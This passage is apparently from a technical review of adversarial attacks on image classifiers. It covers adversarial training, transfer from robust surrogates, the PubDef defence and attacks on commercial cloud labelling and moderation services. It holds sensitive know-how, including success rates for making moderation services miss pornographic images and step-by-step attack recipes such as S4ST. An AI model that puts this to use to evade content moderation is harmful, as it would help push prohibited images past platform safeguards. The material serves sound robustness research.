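Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, unlike a purifier, which leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before. Since 2018, researchers have mostly used the multi-step version that Mądry and colleagues proposed. Perturbations computed on ordinary models have little effect on models trained this way, but perturbations computed on other adversarially trained models, which an attacker can often download, are much more effective.

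### Training on multi-step attacks

Multi-step training shares the min-max objective of one-step training, which is to find the parameters that minimise the average of the highest loss within the budget. Mądry and colleagues approximate that highest loss with several steps of PGD, whereas one-step training relies on a single gradient, which the model can learn to make misleading (gradient masking). In a hypothetical example, an attacker can change one pixel value by up to 8. Lowering the value leaves the loss unchanged, while raising it makes the loss dip slightly until +1 and then climb to a peak at +8. The gradient at the original picture points away from the peak, so a one-step attack moves to −8 and does no damage. PGD starts at a random point between −8 and 8 and recomputes the gradient after every small step. It reaches the peak from any start above +1, which happens 7 times in 16.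 With a new random start in each pass over the training data, the chance of missing the peak ten times in a row is about 0.3%, so the model can reliably lower its loss only by removing the peak.

Real pictures have so many dimensions that PGD gives no guarantee. Still, direct attacks suggest that multi-step training removes errors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with PGD at a budget of 4/255, using each model's own gradients. The attack succeeded on 14% to 42% of pictures, compared with 100% on an ordinary ResNet-50.

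Adversarial training protects less against perturbations larger than those used in training. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with perturbations of up to 2/255. The model correctly classified 60.6% of clean images, 31.5% under a direct attack at 2/255, and 8.2% at 5/255.

Multi-step training takes a lot of compute because each PGD step needs another gradient. Awad and colleagues used a version that needs less, called free adversarial training, which processes each batch several times in a row. They used four passes. Each pass produces gradients for both the model's parameters and the pictures, which are used to update the model and the perturbation. The perturbation carries over to the next pass, so it builds up over several steps without separate passes to compute it.

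### Standard and robust surrogates

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) contains the most extensive comparison of surrogates. It covers nine transfer attacks on 181 models, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The defended models came from RobustBench, a model zoo that includes other defences as well as adversarial training. The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to each group's clean error. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness in its collection.

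| Targets | Clean error | Added by undefended surrogates | Added by the defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attacks built on undefended surrogates had almost no effect on defended targets. Switching to a defended surrogate made the attacks about 3.5 times as effective on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 times as effective on ImageNet, but they still caused far fewer errors than attacks from undefended surrogates caused on undefended targets. Two of the weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, gained little or nothing from the switch. VNI-FGSM, the best attack on defended CIFAR-10 models, gained the most, rising from 3.4 to 17.2 points.

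Awad and colleagues found an even larger difference. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and took ordinary versions of them from a public collection. Testing every pair would have taken too long, so they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, using both versions of each. Their attack, MIG, averages gradients over 20 copies of the picture, from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum. They applied it to 2,000 pictures at 16/255.

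The last column below uses the clean-error equation from the first section, and assumes that the attack corrects none of the target's existing errors.

| Surrogates | Targets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack | Estimated success on pictures first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
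| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

The adversarially trained version of a surrogate was more effective than the standard version in all 32 pairings with adversarially trained targets and in 27 of 32 pairings with standard targets. Most of the exceptions involved closely related models, such as DenseNet-121 attacking DenseNet-201, where a standard surrogate has learned much of what the target has.

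Awad and colleagues call these results a paradox, because defending one model produces a better surrogate for attacking others. The high success rates are less surprising given the attack budget. The researchers trained at 2/255 but attacked at 16/255, and direct attacks at 5/255 had already cut the adversarially trained models' accuracy to between 3% and 13%. It is more surprising that perturbations from standard models still failed on about three-quarters of the pictures, at a budget far beyond the range in which the adversarially trained models are robust.

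The two studies disagree about standard targets. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended surrogates were much worse against undefended models, while Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates were somewhat better. Differences in budget and training strength probably explain this. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer and colleagues reported that slightly robust surrogates, such as models trained at 2/255, can produce more transferable perturbations.

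A larger budget also lets a robust surrogate produce a different kind of perturbation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed ordinary PGD perturbations at 16/255 on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer model. These fooled four standard classifiers on an average of 78.5% of pictures. PGD perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard classifiers on 6.2%. At 4/255, perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled its standard counterpart on only 5.6%. A robust model may change its answer only when a perturbation alters something substantial in the picture, which requires a large budget but also affects other models.

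Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that high success at 16/255 may come from image degradation rather than shared weaknesses. Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation, since attacks made with the standard ResNet-50 had little effect at the same budget. But the two surrogates also had different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

### Explanations for the resistance

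One explanation is that standard and adversarially trained models use different features. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that standard models rely partly on patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training penalises a model for relying on such patterns. A perturbation that changes only these patterns should therefore fool standard models but not adversarially trained ones.

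Another explanation concerns the size and smoothness of the gradient. If g is the target's gradient at picture x, then for a small perturbation

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g · δ, and |g · δ| ≤ ε · ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A small gradient limits the damage from every small perturbation, and a smooth one keeps this approximation accurate over a greater distance. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did find that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers cluster much more closely around zero than those of standard ones.

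A third possibility is that standard and adversarially trained models respond to different spatial frequencies. Perturbations generated on standard models may consist mostly of fine, pixel-to-pixel patterns, while adversarially trained models may respond mainly to coarser ones.

The surrogate comparison by Awad and colleagues shows that the size of the target's gradient alone does not explain the attacks' success rate. The targets, attack method and budget stayed the same, so the targets' gradients were equally small in both tests. Yet the estimated success rate rose from 25% to 80% when the surrogates were adversarially trained. The product g · δ can be small because g is small or because g and δ are nearly perpendicular, and only the second reason depends on the surrogate.

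In a test by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, similar training helped attacks transfer much more than a shared architecture did. When they used a standard ResNet-50 to attack an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, PGD succeeded on 0.4% of pictures. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates with three other architectures succeeded on about 7%, less than a quarter of the 32.2% success rate of a direct attack on the same target.

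Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, computed 264 perturbations for each CIFAR-10 test picture, using 24 public models and 11 attacks, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair. The average similarity was 0.04 among perturbations from standard models and 0.23 among those from models adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. Part of this difference arises because the second group contained fewer models, so a larger share of its pairs came from the same model. But perturbations from this group also had a similarity of 0.17 to those from models trained with a limit on the perturbation's overall size, and those pairs always came from different models. Adversarially trained models evidently share some directions of weakness that standard models don't share with each other.

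LGV, one of the attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tested, continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate, without adversarial training, before attacking. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV added 89.5 points of error to undefended targets but only 3.8 to defended ones. VNI-FGSM, which left the same surrogate unchanged, added 26.8 and 15.6 points, respectively. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training makes the surrogate less robust. If so, a surrogate's perturbations work better on undefended targets and worse on defended ones when further training reduces its robustness.

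The evidence on frequency is less clear. Dong and colleagues had found that blurring the gradient helped mainly against ensemble-trained models, as this explanation predicts, but those models had trained on one-step perturbations. Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced two versions of DenseNet-121 when they classified an ostrich. The standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background, and the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs. This supports the feature explanation, but feather texture is also a fine pattern, so the maps also fit the frequency explanation. A better test would be to remove the fine patterns from a standard model's perturbation, restore the perturbation to its original size and check whether it still transfers.

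On this evidence, adversarially trained models resist attacks transferred from standard surrogates mainly because the perturbations point in directions that hardly affect these models. Small gradients probably also help, and frequency may partly describe which directions matter.

### The transparency game

An attacker who knows that a target is adversarially trained can choose a matching surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much that knowledge helps. In their game, the defender deploys a defended or undefended model, and the attacker picks an attack and a defended or undefended surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the target's total error rate, which the defender tries to keep low. The table shows the attacker's two most important options.

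| Attacker's choice | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| OPS, undefended surrogates | 87.59% | 16.89% | 67.96% | 32.01% |
| VNI-FGSM, defended surrogate | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the attacker may use only undefended surrogates, the defender should always deploy a defended model. OPS is then the best attack, and adds 4.61 points of error on CIFAR-10 and 3.67 on ImageNet. If the attacker may also use defended surrogates, the expected added error rises 3.73-fold to 17.19 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.15-fold to 7.89 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, which used only undefended surrogates, greatly underestimated transfer attacks on defended models. These multiples apply only to the added error,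 and total error on ImageNet rose less sharply, from 32.0% to 36.2%.

Disclosure itself mattered far less. Fenaux and colleagues measured its effect by comparing a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. When the attacker could choose freely among the nine attacks, going first put the defender at no disadvantage on CIFAR-10 and at a disadvantage of 0.18 points on ImageNet. When they limited the attacker to one attack at a time, the disadvantage was never more than 1.04 points.

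On ImageNet, secrecy helps the defender slightly because it can deploy an undefended model 11.73% of the time without the attacker knowing which model is in use. The defender gains from using the undefended model only because that model makes fewer errors on clean pictures. VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate adds 10.62 points of error to undefended models and 8.07 to defended ones. If the payoff counted only added errors, the defender would always choose the defended model, and secrecy would bring no benefit in this version of the game. The results are therefore good evidence that evaluators should include defended surrogates, but weak evidence that companies should hide whether they use a defence.

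An attacker does not need an especially robust surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues chose ten CIFAR-10 surrogates, ranging from the least to the most robust, and found no strong correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success against other defended models. With only ten surrogates, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

### PubDef

Standard adversarial training prepares a model for every perturbation within the budget, including those that only someone with its parameters could find. Sitawarin and colleagues argued that this requirement is too strict. They designed PubDef, a defence against a weaker attacker who can download any public model for the same task and run known attacks on it, but cannot train a surrogate or send the target many queries. PubDef relies on the company that runs the model to prevent other attacks by keeping its parameters and training data secret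 and by monitoring queries.

This attacker has a limited number of strategies. With s public models and a attack methods, there are s × a combinations. In a small version of the game, Sitawarin and colleagues used four surrogates and PGD, and trained four defended models, each against one surrogate. If both sides choose at random with the best possible probabilities, the defender's accuracy averages 73.0%. A single model trained against all four surrogates did much better, with between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against each. PubDef therefore trains one model to minimise

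E[ J(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · J(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

Here xᵢ is the picture perturbed with strategy i, and πᵢ is that strategy's weight. PubDef resembles ensemble adversarial training, but it uses multi-step perturbations, includes robust surrogates, and never uses perturbations computed on the model being trained.

The training recipe is as follows:

1. Sort the public models into four groups according to their training: standard training, adversarial training with a per-pixel limit, adversarial training with a limit on overall size, and training to withstand common image corruptions.
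2. Choose one model from each group, taking the most robust one where the group has a measure of robustness. For ImageNet there were only three groups, because models trained with a limit on overall size were hard to find.
3. Compute PGD perturbations of the training pictures on the chosen models in advance.
4. Train the new model on clean and perturbed pictures.
5. Attack it from every public model. If another member of a group does more damage than the chosen one, swap them and train again.

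Because the perturbations can be prepared once and reused, 50 passes over the training data take about as much computation as 26 passes of ordinary adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues tested each model against all 264 combinations of surrogate and attack and reported its lowest accuracy.

| ImageNet model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
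| Best adversarially trained ResNet-50 from RobustBench | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.5% | 62.3% |

A version of PubDef that adjusted the weights πᵢ during training reached 63.0%. PubDef's 26-point lead over adversarial training comes partly from its higher clean accuracy. Assuming the attacks corrected no existing errors, the strongest attack fooled PubDef on about 21% of the pictures it had first classified correctly, compared with about 43% for the adversarially trained model.

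The comparison may also be unfair to adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 came from a 2020 paper by Salman and colleagues, and the 24 surrogates include a ResNet-50 from the same paper. If these are the same model, its 36.2% accuracy was measured under a direct attack. That test would be realistic for a company that deploys a public model unchanged, but not for one that adversarially trains a private model. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not have this problem, because its surrogates do not include the adversarially trained model. PubDef still led there, with 88.6% accuracy to the adversarially trained model's 68.8%.

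PubDef stayed fairly accurate against surrogates and attacks not used in its training, provided that they resembled those that were. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70.6% under the attacks used in training to 63.0% under the strongest of all 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 90.3% to 88.6%. The strongest ImageNet attack combined momentum, mixed images and blurred gradients, so it resembled the attacks that had defeated the ensemble-trained models of 2017. In the CIFAR-10 tests, attacks crafted on several surrogates at once were no more effective than those crafted on the best single surrogate.

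PubDef was more vulnerable to kinds of surrogates it had not been trained against. When Sitawarin and colleagues left one group of surrogates out of the CIFAR-10 training, the strongest attack always came from that group. Worst-case accuracy fell by 5.2 points when they left out the standard model and by 31.7 when they left out the corruption-trained model. Using all 24 surrogates instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point. PubDef thus seems to benefit more from including every kind of surrogate than from including many surrogates. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who trained a new kind of surrogate might get past it, but they did not test this.

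PubDef also remains vulnerable to attacks outside its threat model. Direct PGD attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%. Square, an attack that tries random changes and uses the target's confidence scores, reduced PubDef's accuracy on ImageNet to 32.3% after 1,000 queries, compared with 57.6% for the adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 8.8% and 67.3%. Adding random noise to each submitted picture disrupts this attack. With enough noise, PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy after 1,000 queries rose to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of the adversarially trained model with the same noise. But the noise also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed most of its advantage on unperturbed pictures.

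### Tuning against transfer and queries

Ordinary training settings also affect how well attacks transfer. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the learning rate, momentum, batch size and weight decay (which keeps parameters small) without adversarial training. They attacked the resulting models with perturbations computed on ten surrogates, and separately with Square, limited to 500 queries. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

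Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, improved robustness to the transfer attack but reduced it against the query attack. For a single CIFAR-10 model, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%. Accuracy under the query attack fell from 26% to 13%, and clean accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, where lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 21% but reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 56%.

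Zimmer and Karame explain this through smoothness. A low learning rate produces a model whose loss curves more sharply as the picture changes. Such a model is easier to attack with queries, because the attacker can find a damaging change nearby. To explain its resistance to transfer, they derive an upper limit on the probability that a perturbation fools both surrogate and target. The target's part of this limit is

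ξ / ( L − ε·B·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σ·ε² )

Here ξ is the target's average loss, L its lowest loss for any wrong label, B the largest size of its gradient and σ its greatest curvature. S is the highest similarity between the gradients of surrogate and target. Zimmer and Karame state that the limit falls as the target becomes less smooth, but in the formula a larger σ makes the denominator smaller and so raises the limit. Lower gradient similarity does reduce the limit, and in their measurements the median similarity fell from about 0.25 to nearly 0 as they lowered the learning rate.

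These models became more resistant to transfer while becoming less smooth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that resistance requires smooth gradients. Their behavior fits the explanation that perturbations fail when they point in the wrong direction for the target. Unlike adversarially trained models, they gained no general robustness, as the query attack showed.

Training on separate data had a similar effect. Seven models trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with their outputs averaged, had 0% accuracy under the transfer attack at the usual learning rate of 0.1. When each of the seven trained on a different seventh of the data, accuracy under transfer was 63%. Clean accuracy fell from 96% to 86%, while accuracy under the query attack barely changed.

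Zimmer and Karame then searched 100 combinations of settings for models with high clean accuracy that were as robust as possible to whichever attack did more damage. The table compares some of the selected models with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, average over the settings tested | 92% | 8% | 28% |
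| One model, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Five models on separate data, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Adversarial training protected better than tuning against both attacks, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Tuning takes less computing time for each finished model, since adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics card, but the search requires training many models. All ten surrogates used default settings, so these results do not show how well a tuned model would withstand an attacker who also lowered the surrogates' learning rate. That attack is the obvious one to try next, given the results with adversarially trained surrogates.

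## Cloud image classification and moderation, 2018 to 2026

Outsiders can only upload an image to the cloud services sold by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba and read the labels returned, whereas researchers who attack adversarially trained models can usually inspect them. Reported success rates on these services range from about 6% to almost 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how studies decide whether the service made a mistake.

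### Deciding when a cloud service is wrong

An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 fixed labels, while a cloud service returns a list of labels from its own, much larger vocabulary, with a confidence score for each. For an unaltered photograph of a baseball, Amazon's Rekognition returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. This result is correct only if labels below the top one count.

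Mao and colleagues dealt with this problem more carefully than most. For each ImageNet class and each platform, they read all the labels that the platform returned for unaltered pictures of that class and selected the suitable ones by hand. They also ignored labels with low confidence. The threshold was 50% for Amazon and Google but 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give low scores to many of their labels. A response P matches a class c if

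there is a label l in P with confidence s > σ, and l is in M_c

where M_c is the set of accepted labels and σ is the threshold. The platform misclassifies a picture if its response doesn't match the correct class. Mao and colleagues also recorded a "matching rate", the share of pictures for which the response matches the wrong class that the surrogate chose. One response can match both classes, so a matched picture is not always a misclassified one.

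If M_c, the set of accepted labels, leaves out suitable ones, the misclassification rate is too high and the matching rate too low. If the set is too broad, the reverse happens. Some sets were broad, and one accepted "sports" for a baseball.

Other researchers have used simpler rules for deciding whether an attack succeeded. In untargeted tests, many count a success whenever the top label changes, even if it only changes from "dog" to "mammal". In targeted tests, they usually look for the chosen label, or a similar one, anywhere on the list. Google can return ten labels, so an attack can have ten chances to match.

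### Errors without a surrogate

Some attacks on cloud services need neither a surrogate nor any queries. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, added noise to 100 photographs of cats, rotated them or removed their colour, using four settings for each kind of change. An attack succeeded if the top label was not "cat". With suitable settings, noise made the Google, Microsoft and Clarifai services mislabel almost every picture. Amazon's service still labelled more than half correctly, and Goodman and Wei guessed that it cleaned pictures before classifying them.

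Amazon labelled 99 of the 100 unaltered cat images correctly, Google and Clarifai 97 each, and Microsoft only 58. The noise can therefore account for at most 58 of Microsoft's errors.

The changes were also large. The lightest Gaussian noise had a variance of 0.05. If that refers to a scale from 0 to 1, as is usual in the software that Goodman and Wei used, the typical change was about 57 on the 0 to 255 scale, well above the 16 common in transfer studies. Their other attack blended each photograph with a different picture and succeeded more than 98% of the time. The success rate was closest to 100% when the cat photograph made up only 10% to 20% of the blend. A person could still recognise the cat, but a classifier could reasonably label the other picture instead.

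Even changes that leave the main subject alone can cause errors. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) replaced the backgrounds of 100 animal photographs with solid black or white. Baidu's animal classifier then got 40% wrong. Two of their three local models did worse, with error rates of 56% to 80%, and the third, Inception v3, did about as well as Baidu's.

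Optimised attacks on cloud services therefore have to outperform plain distortion of the same size. Goodman and Wei's tests cannot provide that comparison for attacks at 16/255 because they used much stronger noise.

### Moderation services

Moderation services flag pictures that a website may not want to publish. Li, Ji and colleagues tested five such services with 100 pornographic, 100 violent and 100 political pictures that they collected and labelled themselves. For each service, they attacked only the pictures it had already flagged, so pictures it missed without an attack do not inflate the success rates. The table gives the results for pornographic pictures.

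| Service | Flagged before the attack | Success of plain image processing | Success of attacks that used queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 95 of 100 | 100% | 13% to 46% |
| Google | 90 of 100 | 100% | 59% to 78% |
| Amazon | 84 of 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Alibaba | 67 of 100 | 100% | 12% to 36% |
| Microsoft Azure | 54 of 100 | 100% | 54% to 91% |

The 100% figures do not refer to a fixed perturbation budget. For some kinds of processing, Li, Ji and colleagues increased the strength until the service stopped flagging the picture, and the strongest changes badly damaged the picture. The other attacks needed a few thousand queries. Queries cost $0.17 to $1.50 per thousand at the time, which would have deterred few attackers.

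For violent pictures, the services' failure to flag unaltered images was a bigger problem than these attacks. Google flagged only 30 of the 100, Baidu 32 and Alibaba 67.

*Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) measured query-free transfer to Google's moderation service at a budget of 16/255. It used 100 pictures and treated Google's answers to the unaltered versions as correct. Its attack stopped Google from flagging 65% of the pictures with one surrogate and 69% with another. TSAIL's momentum attack from the 2017 competition achieved 38% and 39%. These services were specialised detectors, unlike the multimodal models in a later section.

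The same attack worked on Google's ordinary labelling service. It makes the activations in a middle layer of the surrogate as uniform as possible, rather than pushing the picture towards another label. Jia and colleagues reasoned that models for different tasks detect similar simple features in their early layers, so a picture that disrupts those features should disrupt all the models. Google's top label changed for 75% to 77% of 100 ImageNet photographs, compared with 59% to 63% for the momentum attack. The reference was Google's label for the unaltered photograph, so a change from one correct label to another counted as an error.

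### Four platforms and 180 settings

Mao and colleagues carried out the most systematic study of cloud classifiers. They chose 200 ImageNet photographs, 20 from each of ten classes, and perturbed each with 180 combinations of surrogate model and attack. They sent the 36,000 perturbed pictures to the cloud platforms of Google, Amazon and Baidu, and to Alibaba's Aliyun.

Most of the combinations, 162 of them, used ResNet surrogates. Mao and colleagues varied the depth of these models (three options), whether they were pretrained on all of ImageNet, and whether the training data was plain, randomly augmented, or adversarial. They paired every version with nine attacks. The other 18 combinations used VGG-16 and Inception v3. To imitate an attacker with limited resources, they trained the surrogates on only about 500 photographs per class. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1,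 or about 25/255. They acknowledged that people could notice mild noise at this level and described the experiment as a stress test.

The table gives averages over the ResNet settings.

| Platform | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

An attacker who picked a setting at random could expect these rates. They are much lower than the 75% or more that Jia and colleagues measured on Google, even though Mao and colleagues used a larger budget. Jia and colleagues used a better attack, but they also counted any change in the top label as a success, whereas Mao and colleagues accepted any suitable label above the threshold as correct.

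Errors on clean photographs could account for much of the lowest rates. If Amazon had missed 3% of them, for example, that would make up almost half of its 7.1%.

Mao and colleagues took the matching rates as evidence against the view that targeted attacks almost never transfer, but their experiment is a weak test of targeted transfer. They used only ten classes, accepted some broad labels, and did not report how often the responses to unaltered pictures already matched the surrogate's wrong class. They also included pictures from untargeted attacks, in which the attacker chose no target label.

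In a second experiment, they perturbed 200 photographs of faces and submitted them to gender classifiers on three of the platforms. Google did not offer one. Amazon again made few errors, labelling 2.8% of women as men and 3.6% of men as women. Baidu mislabelled 6.9% of women and 11.7% of men, and Aliyun mislabelled 8.2% of women and 4.9% of men.

Mao and colleagues warned readers not to rank the platforms by these results. The object test covered ten classes, they picked the accepted labels by hand, and the threshold was five times as high for some platforms as for others. The ranking also depends on the measure. Aliyun had the lowest misclassification rate for objects but nearly the highest matching rate, while Baidu had the second-highest misclassification rate and the lowest matching rate.

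### Why one-step attacks did better

The single-step attack FGSM had a misclassification rate about 7 percentage points higher than PGD, its iterative counterpart, with ResNet surrogates. With VGG surrogates, the difference was about 15 points. Attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation did worse than PGD.

Mao and colleagues concluded that attacks transfer badly when they use too much information from the surrogate, and that the gradient at the original picture is probably the part that transfers best. Kurakin and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation, overfitting, in 2016.

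Their data also support a simpler explanation. FGSM uses the full ε on almost all of a picture's n values, so the overall size of its perturbation is roughly

‖δ‖₂ = ε · √n

which is the largest size that the budget allows. PGD can reach the limit on some values while changing others much less, so its perturbation is usually smaller overall. Across the attacks, the overall size had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the misclassification rate. For the largest change to any single value, the correlation was at most 0.41, and it practically disappeared once Mao and colleagues accounted for overall size.

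They then tested the effect of perturbation size directly. They changed every pixel value at random by +0.1 or −0.1, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. This noise is as large as an FGSM perturbation but is generated without a gradient. The table compares the noise with FGSM. The FGSM figures are estimated from Mao and colleagues' published regressions, assuming that FGSM's advantage over other attacks was the same on every platform.

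| Platform | FGSM, ResNet surrogates (estimate) | Random noise | FGSM, VGG-16 surrogate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 30% | 39.1% | 45% |
| Baidu | 26% | 36.7% | 42% |
| Aliyun | 14% | 25.4% | 30% |
| Amazon | 14% | 16.5% | 29% |

Random noise caused more errors than FGSM did with an average ResNet surrogate. FGSM did better only with VGG-16, and by just 5 or 6 points on three of the four platforms. The surrogate had to misclassify the noisy images, so noise without this selection might have done slightly worse. Even so, most of the errors in this study could have come from image degradation rather than weaknesses shared with the surrogate. One-step attacks probably did better than iterative ones largely because they changed the images more.

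### Laboratory rules on commercial platforms

Several rules from earlier experiments on local models did not hold on the platforms.

- Earlier researchers had found that simpler surrogates transfer better. For objects, the depth of the ResNet surrogate made no clear difference. Among the VGG surrogates, the 16-layer version did about 8 points better than the versions with 11, 13 and 19 layers.
- An earlier comparison of 18 models had found that perturbations from VGG models transfer widely, while others mostly transfer within their own family. Mao and colleagues found no family that was consistently best.
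- Attackers often make the surrogate more confident in the wrong label by widening the gap between its two highest logits. A wider gap did not reliably help on the platforms. The gap between the two highest probabilities predicted success better, perhaps because a model can multiply all its logits by a constant without changing any label.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that a good surrogate is simply one that resembles the target. Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate, and so presumably more like a commercial model. It raised the matching rate by about 2 points but lowered the misclassification rate by about the same amount. If similarity were a single property that helped transfer, both rates should have risen. The effects are small, though, and in the gender test pretraining increased both kinds of error.

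Mao and colleagues also advise attackers to start from pictures that the surrogate misclassifies before any perturbation, because these fooled the platforms more often. Part of this effect may be ordinary classification error, since a picture that is hard for the surrogate is probably hard for the platform too, even without a perturbation.

The study's main weakness as a guide to risk is the age of its attacks. All nine had been published by 2017, and none used the blurred gradients or random input changes that had defeated the ensemble-trained models. An average over these attacks is weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could achieve.

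### Later tests on Google Cloud Vision

Stronger attacks have since had much higher success rates on Google's labelling service. *StyLess* (2023) used a ResNet-50 to compute untargeted perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet pictures. These changed Google's top label 85.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for an existing combination of attacks. Both rates use the lenient rule for untargeted attacks, so they are not comparable with the 23.2% that Mao and colleagues reported.

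Targeted tests provide better evidence of transfer, because image degradation rarely produces the chosen label. Four of them report rates:

- RAP, from *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022);
- M3D, from *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022);
- DWP, from *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022);
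- S4ST, from Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*.

All four count labels similar to the chosen one as successes. M3D and S4ST used a perturbation budget of 16/255. The comparison attack differs from row to row.

| Attack | Surrogate | Pictures | Labels that can count | Comparison attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | ResNet-50 | 500 | Any of the ten returned | 46% | 68% |
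| M3D | ResNet-50 | 100 for each of five chosen labels | Any of the ten returned | 12% | 38% |
| DWP | Four standard networks | 100 that Google labelled correctly | Any with confidence above 50% | 27% | 50% |
| S4ST | ResNet-50 | 100 for each of five chosen labels | Any returned | 39% | 55% |
| S4ST | Several models | The same | Any returned | – | 86% |

DRA, from *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), also used a ResNet-50 surrogate and counted similar labels as successes. It did better on Google than plain PGD and an earlier targeted attack, and made the service label a hamster and an arctic fox as corn. DRA requires more data and computation than S4ST because its surrogate was trained further on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, while S4ST uses an ordinary public model.

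The attacks can be compared only within a row, where the images, target labels and lists of similar labels are the same. All three differed between the tests of RAP and S4ST, so RAP's 68% and S4ST's 55% don't show which attack is stronger, even though both used the same kind of surrogate.

Some of the accepted labels were very loose. In the M3D test, "dog" counted as a success when the chosen label was "bulldog". More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so if the researchers drew their pictures evenly from ImageNet, about one in ten would have matched without any attack. Bulldog had the highest success rate of the five labels, at 61%. Without bulldog, M3D's average falls from 38% to 33%, and the comparison attack's falls from 12% to about 9%.

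In the S4ST test, Google's "snout" counted as a match for "hippopotamus", and "ducks" as a match for "goose". Liu, Peng and colleagues found that no unaltered pictures produced an accepted label, but they checked this only on Baidu, where the only accepted label for a hippopotamus was the Chinese word for the animal. The check does not measure how often Google returns "snout" for an ordinary photograph of a dog or a horse.

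The choice of labels can also greatly affect an average success rate. Liu, Peng and colleagues reran SASD-WS, an earlier attack, with the same five labels. On Google, it produced "street sign" or a similar label for only 2% of pictures, but it succeeded 57% to 68% of the time with each of the other four labels. The success rate for "street sign" was 39% on Azure and 79% on Baidu.

### How S4ST transfers

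S4ST is an iterative attack with momentum and blurred gradients. Before each of its 900 steps, it makes random changes to the picture:

1. Divide the picture into six blocks.
2. Enlarge or shrink each block at random, by a factor of up to 1.7. An enlarged block is cropped to its old size, and black pixels fill the space around a shrunken one.
3. Flip the whole picture, or change its brightness, contrast, saturation or hue.
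4. Compute the gradient on the changed picture and use it to update the perturbation.

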